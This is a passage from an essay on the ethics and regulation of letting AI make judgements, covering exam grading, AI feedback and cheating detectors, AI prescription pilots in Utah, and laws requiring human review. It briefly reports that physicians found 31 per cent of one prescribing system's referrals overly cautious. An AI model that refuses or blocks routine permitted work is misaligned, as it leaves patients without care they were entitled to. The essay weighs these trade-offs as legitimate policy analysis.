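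Ofqual had reasons not to accept the teachers' grades as they stood. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out.

HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair* reports that the model lowered about 40 per cent of A-level results. Since 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, most of these students lost a single grade, but some of them lost a university place as a result. Students protested, and the government abandoned the model within days of the results. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's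 *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

HuffPost UK says that the model hit poorer teenagers hardest, but Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that overall reductions were similar across social groups, although they were larger for richer students at the top grades and for poorer students at the lower ones. But the exception for small groups of students favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The proportion of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

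Inaccuracy was clearly part of the objection. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model's prediction was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is a loose standard when there are only seven possible results and one grade can decide a university place. Teachers had not ranked students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam results, which meant the tests left out any errors teachers would make in ranking.

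However, the public accepted the replacement, which was probably less accurate overall because it kept the teachers' optimistic grades and raised others. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, as Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair* reports. Taylor may be right, but the public's reaction is weak evidence for his claim, because the replacement only raised grades and people rarely protest about a mark that is too high.

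Some critics had objected to the principle before anyone saw the results. Correspondence in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) warns that students would be judged on their schools' past results and "not on individual merit". This combines two complaints, that a school's past results could lower a strong student's grade and that they should not count towards it at all. If a model gave every student exactly the grade they would have got in the exam, an excellent student at a historically weak school would lose nothing because of previous pupils. But the grade would still rest partly on what those pupils did, and the student would have had no chance to prove the prediction wrong. An exam gives students that chance, which is part of why they have earned the result.

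This second complaint is one of principle, and part of it also applies to the teachers' estimates, which were predictions too, though based on the student's own work. It does not apply to a language model that reads and marks an exam script. The events of 2020 are therefore a poor argument against AI marking, but a much better one against using AI to predict the results of exams that nobody has taken.

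### What exam regulators allow

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it wants to guard against bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rules define an assessor as "a person". The rules apply even when a school or college does the marking. Ofqual also thinks that using AI as the only remote invigilator would probably break the rules.

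Ofqual encourages exam boards to use AI to check human marking. In a 2026 update, it said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. New Jersey, where a machine alone scores most essays in the state tests, would have to change its system to comply with Ofqual's rules.

Better evidence could remove Ofqual's worry about inaccuracy. The requirement for a human assessor would remain however accurate the AI became, but Ofqual could rewrite that rule. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions. The e-Assessment Association, whose members include companies that sell assessment technology, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* for moving faster. It points out that human examiners get tired and drift from the standard they started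 with.

British universities set their own marking rules, but they have a legal reason to be careful about delegating marking to AI. Students can complain to an independent adjudicator about an unfair procedure, but not about a matter of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this exemption applies only if an expert has formed a view of the work. If an academic only signs off an AI system's mark, a student could ask who decided it, and the adjudicator could investigate. The university may therefore have to defend marks that students could not previously challenge. This would improve accountability if someone at the university could explain the mark.

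### Comments on a draft

AI comments can help students improve their work. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues (2024) asked 459 German secondary students to write an argumentative essay in English and then revise it. Those who received comments from a language model improved their essays slightly more than those who received no feedback, by 0.19 standard deviations, and reported more motivation. Jacob Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared comments from ChatGPT with comments from trained teachers and found the teachers' comments better on four of five criteria, though today's models are much stronger than the one they tested.

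Having an AI system judge which comments are better would be quicker, but *MAGIC* (2025) found that such a judge favoured AI feedback when people did not. As with the mathematics chatbots in Turkey, the better test is whether students later do well without help.

Students value comments less when they know an AI wrote them. Tanya Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024) asked 457 university students to rate human and AI feedback on their work, before and after learning its source. Once they knew the source, students rated the AI feedback lower and were more likely to prefer the human feedback. A teacher could avoid this by hiding the source, but that would deceive students about whether anyone had read their work.

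Some people think a student is owed a reader even if the AI's comments are excellent:

1. A teacher who asks a student to write for a reader invites the student to address somebody.
2. A student who accepts this invitation is owed a person who takes in what they have written.
3. An AI system is not such a person.
4. So a teacher who passes on the AI's comments without reading the work wrongs the student.

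The second premise is convincing when a student has written about a parent's death or spent weeks on an argument meant to change the reader's mind, but it is implausible for a punctuation exercise. A language model can respond to an argument in detail, so the third premise depends on the idea that writing should be able to affect someone, for instance by persuading or moving them. Williamson quotes two assessment researchers who ask how students would write differently if they knew their audience could not "understand and react to it".

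This is an objection of principle, since more accurate comments would not resolve it. But it does not imply that a teacher must read every draft. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 150 students' drafts needs 25 hours, so the alternative to AI comments is often no comments, or comments that arrive after the student has moved on. If an AI system comments on the early drafts and the teacher reads the final essay, students get faster help and their teacher still reads their work. Some students may also be more willing to show a bad first draft to a machine.

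Teachers learn about their students by reading their work. A history teacher who reads thirty essays may notice that half the class thinks the Treaty of Versailles ended the Second World War, and explain it again in the next lesson. An AI system can list the most common mistakes, and may do so more thoroughly than a tired teacher. But it is less likely to report that a student who normally takes risks has become more cautious, unless someone asks. Teachers would keep much of this knowledge if they read a few drafts in full each time.

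Consequentialists should therefore favour AI comments that students would otherwise not get, provided the students revise their work themselves. A deontologist would add that teachers must disclose where the comments come from and read any work they have promised to read. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the teacher still knows the students. A teacher who used the hours saved to talk to students about their writing would show good character, unlike one who never looked at it.

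### When teachers use what students may not

In February 2025 Ella Stapleton, a student at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" in a business professor's lecture notes (Hill, 2025, *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*). The course restricted students' use of AI. Stapleton made a formal complaint and asked for her tuition fees back, and the professor later admitted to using several AI tools and acknowledged the need for transparency (Fortune, 2025). The university refused the refund.

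Stapleton's complaint concerned lecture notes, but people make the same charge of unfairness against teachers who grade with AI while forbidding students to use it. The charge fails if the reason for the ban applies only to students. Students write essays to learn to write, and a chatbot that writes the essay defeats that purpose. Teachers mark essays to give students accurate marks and useful comments, and a chatbot might serve that purpose well. Maths teachers may use answer books that are off limits to pupils for the same reason.

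The charge is stronger when teachers ban AI for other reasons. If students must not pass off a machine's words as their own, teachers should not do so in their comments. A teacher who bans AI because it is unreliable needs to explain why it is reliable enough to judge the students. Students who pay for a professor's expertise may also fairly complain if they get text they could have generated at home. Teachers can answer the charge of dishonesty by telling students how they use AI and why the rules differ, but this does not make up for poor teaching.

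### Accusing a student of cheating

A false finding of cheating can harm a student far more than a wrong mark, which usually loses them a few points. Students who use AI in coursework without saying so could lose an entire GCSE or A level, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

Early programs for detecting AI-written text were very unreliable for some students. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the programs classified 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The programs looked for predictable wording, which is common in writing by people with a limited vocabulary. Detectors have improved greatly since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the best of those they tested made almost no errors on longer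 passages.

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| AI-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 18 | About 10 | About 35% |

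Teachers by themselves are no better than AI detectors at identifying AI-written work. When Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written exam answers at the University of Reading, markers failed to flag 94 per cent of them. A detector may therefore be more accurate than a teacher, so the case against letting it decide cannot rest on accuracy alone.

The better objection is that an accused student must be able to answer the evidence. If an essay cites a book that doesn't exist, a teacher can ask the student to explain the citation. If the evidence is a score of 98 per cent from a detector, an innocent student can reply only that the detector is wrong. A finding of cheating also condemns the student, so Feinberg's point about punishment applies, and deontologists have good reason to insist that a person hear the student and make the decision.

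Wonkhe describes a case in which a business student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation and offered a detection tool's result as evidence. The adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the work than to the tool's result. The same principle should apply to students accused of using AI. A fair hearing might let them show earlier drafts or discuss the essay's argument.

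A consequentialist would also weigh how many students cheat without being caught, since unpunished cheating devalues honest students' grades. This could justify using a detector to choose whom to question, but relying more on supervised exams would often be better because they leave less cheating to detect. A virtue ethicist would also care how a teacher raises a suspicion. Asking "How did you write this?" gives a student a chance to be honest, which an automatic penalty does not.

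### Deciding what a student studies next

An AI system that chooses a student's next exercise can correct most of its mistakes within minutes, for example by offering harder fractions if the first ones are too easy. Placing a student in a lower-level course is more serious because a mistake can go unnoticed, since a student who never takes the harder course can't show that they would have passed it.

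*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (2021), by Peter Bergman, Elizabeth Kopko and Julio Rodriguez, tested an algorithm for deciding which students must take remedial courses. These courses cost money but do not count towards a degree, and American colleges often use a short test to decide who must take them. The experiment randomly assigned new students to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm that also used information such as their school grades. The algorithm placed considerably more students in college-level courses without reducing the pass rate. Like the 2020 model, it relied on earlier students' results, but it used them to admit students to courses where they could then show their ability. The experiment compared the algorithm with a test, so it does not show that the algorithm would do better than a teacher who knows the student.

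A consequentialist would delegate course placement to an AI system if students learn more as a result, and would occasionally let students try a harder course than the system recommends, to find out whether it underestimates them. Deontologists can accept the system's prediction as advice, but would hold that a student who knows the risk of failing has a strong claim to attempt the harder course. Virtue ethicists would want students to learn to judge for themselves what they need to practise. A system that always chooses for them could leave them dependent on it, even if each choice is good.

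Some of these choices also depend on what the education is for. A system might correctly predict that a 15-year-old would gain more marks by dropping music and spending the time on maths. Whether she should depends on how much music matters to her, and a teacher who treats the prediction as the answer has decided for her how much it matters.

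## What current rules allow AI to decide

Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker is one of a growing number of rules about which judgements AI may make. Rule-makers have to decide which kind of objection to address. A rule meant to prevent AI's mistakes can set a test and allow any system that passes, but a rule based on an objection to AI making the judgement at all has to keep a person in charge. Utah has chosen tests, while California, Illinois and the European Union mostly require a person.

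### Utah's tests

Most American states' laws assume that drugs are prescribed by licensed humans, and some states are legislating to keep it that way, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Utah can set such a rule aside for one company for up to 12 months, with extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo, but "nothing is excluded forever", so Utah treats every objection to delegating a medical decision as dependent on circumstances.

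Doctronic's permission to renew prescriptions came first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the title, allows the system to renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. Physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

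The state has since tightened these terms. Physicians must now approve the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs in advance. This is sensible, because 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well. The state also removed flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, from the list.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that its agreement with physicians was 91 per cent, or 97 per cent counting every renewal that either the first or a second reviewer found appropriate. The second figure makes the system look better because it had to satisfy only one of two doctors. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, reviewers agree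 with the system as often as they agree with each other. As with essay marking, this makes the system a typical member of the group but doesn't show that the group is right.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit. The absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety at this scale. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such case among 250 patients. The first stage can therefore reveal frequent faults, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare, deadly one.

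Nolla's acne pilot carries less risk because the system may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a capsule that can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla can apply to move from advance approval by two physicians to later review only after the physicians have consistently agreed with the system and it has missed none of these exclusions across hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event returns the whole service to advance approval. Patients can ask for a free video consultation with a doctor at any time, which gives them the real alternative that meaningful consent requires.

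Both companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money. Injured patients can still sue, but it is less certain that they would win. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

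### What the doctors object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new interactions. The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal.

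In its proposal, Doctronic claims by contrast that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals without any contact with the patient. If that is true, the board compared the AI with what doctors ought to do, while Doctronic compared it with what they actually do. A consequentialist should compare it with actual practice, since that is the care patients would otherwise receive. But even the board's standard doesn't clearly favour doctors, because the agreement requires the system to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies at every renewal, which a busy doctor may not manage. The independent evaluation needs to determine whether the system notices what matters in the answers.

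The American College of Physicians (2026) also opposes autonomous renewals. It argues that a system's agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, including evidence on wrongly refused refills and on important problems that the system misses. The College opposes the change "unless and until" such evidence exists, so this objection is contingent on the evidence. In the same letter, the College also says that AI should "complement, not supplant" physicians' judgement. Evidence could not satisfy that principle, and the College does not explain why it should apply to a routine renewal.

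The American Medical Association calls for oversight of AI in proportion to its risk, in a way that also supports responsible innovation. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist physicians.

These bodies know medicine well, but their members also stand to lose income and status if AI takes over prescribing. All 11 signatories of the board's letter are physicians or physician assistants. The companies have the opposite interest. One way to allow for both interests is to ask whether each side would accept its own standard if the roles were reversed. Doctors have never had to produce peer-reviewed evidence that their ordinary refills are safe, and Doctronic would be unlikely to accept a rival's safety record compiled by the rival's own staff.

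### Examining a device as if it were a doctor

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence.

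The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it suggests separately rating each device on the kind of activity it performs and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA would then assess the device's competence before sale, in a process loosely modelled on clinician credentialing, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. The paper is not binding, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that it is not even draft guidance and that it contains 26 questions, some of them about monitoring devices after sale and about AI agents. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

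The way doctors are assessed suits language models better than the FDA's usual methods do. A blood test has a single purpose, so its maker can measure how often the result is right. Nobody can test a language model or a doctor on everything a patient might say. Examiners test some of a candidate doctor's abilities and infer the rest, and the new doctor then works under supervision. Utah's stages resemble that supervised period, and the state's slides list a "digital residency" among its long-term ideas.

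Examiners can infer a lot from a sample of a candidate's abilities because human abilities tend to go together. A candidate who recognises a rare disease from a written case can almost certainly also get a worried patient to describe a headache. Bean and colleagues found that this does not hold for language models, which did far better on written cases than in conversation with users. An examination for AI would therefore have to directly test many abilities that examiners take for granted in people. It would also have to be repeated, since a company can replace its model overnight.

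A doctor can also lose their licence. With AI, the company has to face that threat instead. Utah can end a company's AI pilot at any time and for any reason. That is more power than a licensing board has over a doctor, though a doctor has more to lose than the company does.

### Rules that require a person

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity; only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. The AI must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

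The last requirement reflects Eric Loomis's complaint that he was sentenced partly on other people's records. The Act's main rule extends an older restriction to software. California already barred insurers' unlicensed staff, such as clerks and accountants, from refusing care as medically unnecessary. The rule seems to be aimed less at machines than at insurers, which keep the money when they refuse care. That makes the objection depend on who runs the system and what they gain, so a more accurate AI would not remove it.

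Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The state said it aimed to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect therapists' jobs. Protecting jobs is a reason to regulate employment, but it does not show that an AI therapist wrongs anybody.

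The first aim depends on evidence, and some of the evidence counts against the ban. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Those who used it improved considerably more. Because the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, and researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, it does not show that the chatbot could safely replace a therapist. But many people in Illinois are also choosing between a chatbot and no treatment. The ban doesn't cover general chatbots that never claim to offer therapy, and people will keep confiding in those. Illinois may therefore have kept out products designed and tested for therapy while still allowing general chatbots that were not.

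One could defend the ban on principle, since therapy depends on a relationship more than most treatment does, and perhaps only a person can take part in that relationship. If so, that is a stronger reason to tell people they are talking to a chatbot than to stop an adult who knows this from choosing one.

The European Union's rules are broader. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The idea goes back at least to 1978, when France prohibited courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Neither rule has an exception for accurate systems, so both seem to rest on an objection of principle.

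Under Article 22's other exceptions, a company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, the article therefore protects a chance to respond more than a right to a human decision, and the former is easier to defend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision just as well.

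The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a third approach. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems that decide who is admitted to a school or university, mark students' work, judge what level of education suits someone or watch for cheating in tests. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Schools must assign the oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. Those staff must be able to override or stop the system, and they need to know about automation bias. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

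The oversight duties do not require a teacher to approve each mark. A school could let AI mark a thousand essays as long as a competent person monitored it and could step in. That is probably wiser than requiring a signature on every script, because people are bad at overriding good systems case by case. The Act's preamble is stricter about courts, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This difference fits the view that a human decision matters most when the state condemns somebody.

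### Why refusals get more protection than approvals

California allows an insurer's software to approve a treatment but not to refuse one. German law explicitly makes the same distinction, allowing an insurer to settle a claim automatically if the customer gets what they asked for. In 2025 the American insurers' trade association announced that from 2027 its members would issue at least 80 per cent of electronic approvals in real time, while clinicians would continue to review refusals. Even once Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions by itself, it will have to refer clinically uncertain cases to a physician.

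The rule is easy to justify for insurance. The patient's own doctor has already recommended the treatment, so only an automated refusal would override a professional's judgement. The rule ensures that at least one professional has agreed to whatever happens. This justification does not apply to Nolla, because no doctor has recommended the acne cream before the system prescribes it.

The costs of error also differ from one decision to the next, as does the answer that pays.

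| Decision | Harm from a wrong yes | Harm from a wrong no | Answer that pays the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance cover for a treatment | Wasted money, sometimes a needless procedure | An untreated illness | No |
| Acne prescription by app | Irritated skin, or a risk in an undeclared pregnancy | Acne until the patient sees a doctor | Yes |
| University place | Another applicant loses the place | This applicant loses the place | Usually neither |

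A consequentialist would have people check the answers that do the most harm when wrong, which for insurance means refusals and for dangerous drugs means approvals. It also matters whether anyone else would notice the mistake. Someone who is refused knows it and can appeal, while someone wrongly given a drug may never find out, which favours checking approvals. But appeals catch few wrong refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against fewer than 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most of the other refusals may have been correct, but if even a small share were wrong, a great many patients were affected.

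Deontologists can argue that a refusal burdens someone, who is owed a justification, while people who get what they asked for have no complaint. This is right when the request affects only the person making it and that person understands it. It fails for university places, because admitting one applicant means rejecting another, and for prescriptions, because patients rely on the prescriber to protect them from drugs they should not take. The patient whose antibiotic reacted with a cholesterol drug got the treatment they asked for and still had good reason to complain.

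Refusing a request can be kinder than approving it. A good doctor sometimes has to tell a coughing patient that antibiotics won't help, which takes more patience and courage than writing the prescription. If software issues all the approvals immediately and a person has to handle every refusal, refusing becomes slower and more expensive than approving.

Someone independent should check whichever answer makes the operator money. This principle, based on conflict of interest, is better than a general rule that refusals need a person and approvals do not, which none of the three theories supports. California's law roughly follows the principle. In Utah's pilots, it would mean checking approvals. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and a customer who gets no prescription has little reason to keep paying. At Doctronic,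 physicians judged 31 per cent of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious, and a founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be good for patients, who can fall ill when their medicine runs out. But someone outside the company should check the effect of the tuning, because the company would have a reason to loosen the system even if it were not overcautious.

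### What a signature secures

Rules that require a human decision usually treat a signature as proof that a person decided. Doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, and a former company doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna's software was a simple program that compared diagnoses with approved procedures. California's later Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who clicked through a list of refusals might satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

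Employers can also require professionals to approve decisions while removing their discretion over them. STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, and set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee found that the company's refusal rate for such care had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating its reviews. The rise does not prove that the extra refusals were wrong or that the algorithm caused them, but employees who have to stay within 1 per cent of a prediction aren't really judging the case. Medicare's promise that a clinician will make the final decision in its pilot of AI reviews has a similar weakness, because the companies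 running the reviews receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

In Utah, every prescription renewed through Doctronic's AI system carries a licensed physician's name, even at the stage when no physician sees most cases before the drug is dispensed. The state describes the physician as approving these renewals through the system's governing protocol. Yet under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state will not discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber. The waiver is fair, since nobody should lose a licence over a decision they never saw. But it also means that patients can use the name to find out whom to contact, and perhaps whom to sue, but not as evidence that a doctor considered their case. Utah does at least publish the stage at which advance review ends, which is more honest than having physicians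 sign for cases they have no time to review.

Some lawmakers and courts have tried to look beyond who signed a decision to who made it in practice, which is also what distinguishes delegation from decision support. Since July 2026 an Arizona law has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score, if lenders relied heavily on that score. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision because its staff's role was little more than symbolic.

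This is hard to prove. Patients cannot see how long a reviewer spent on their file, and Uber's drivers had to go to court to find out what its staff had done. A regulator could require insurers to record how long each review takes and how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation. It could also add unannounced test cases in which the recommendation is deliberately wrong, and publish how many each insurer's doctors catch.
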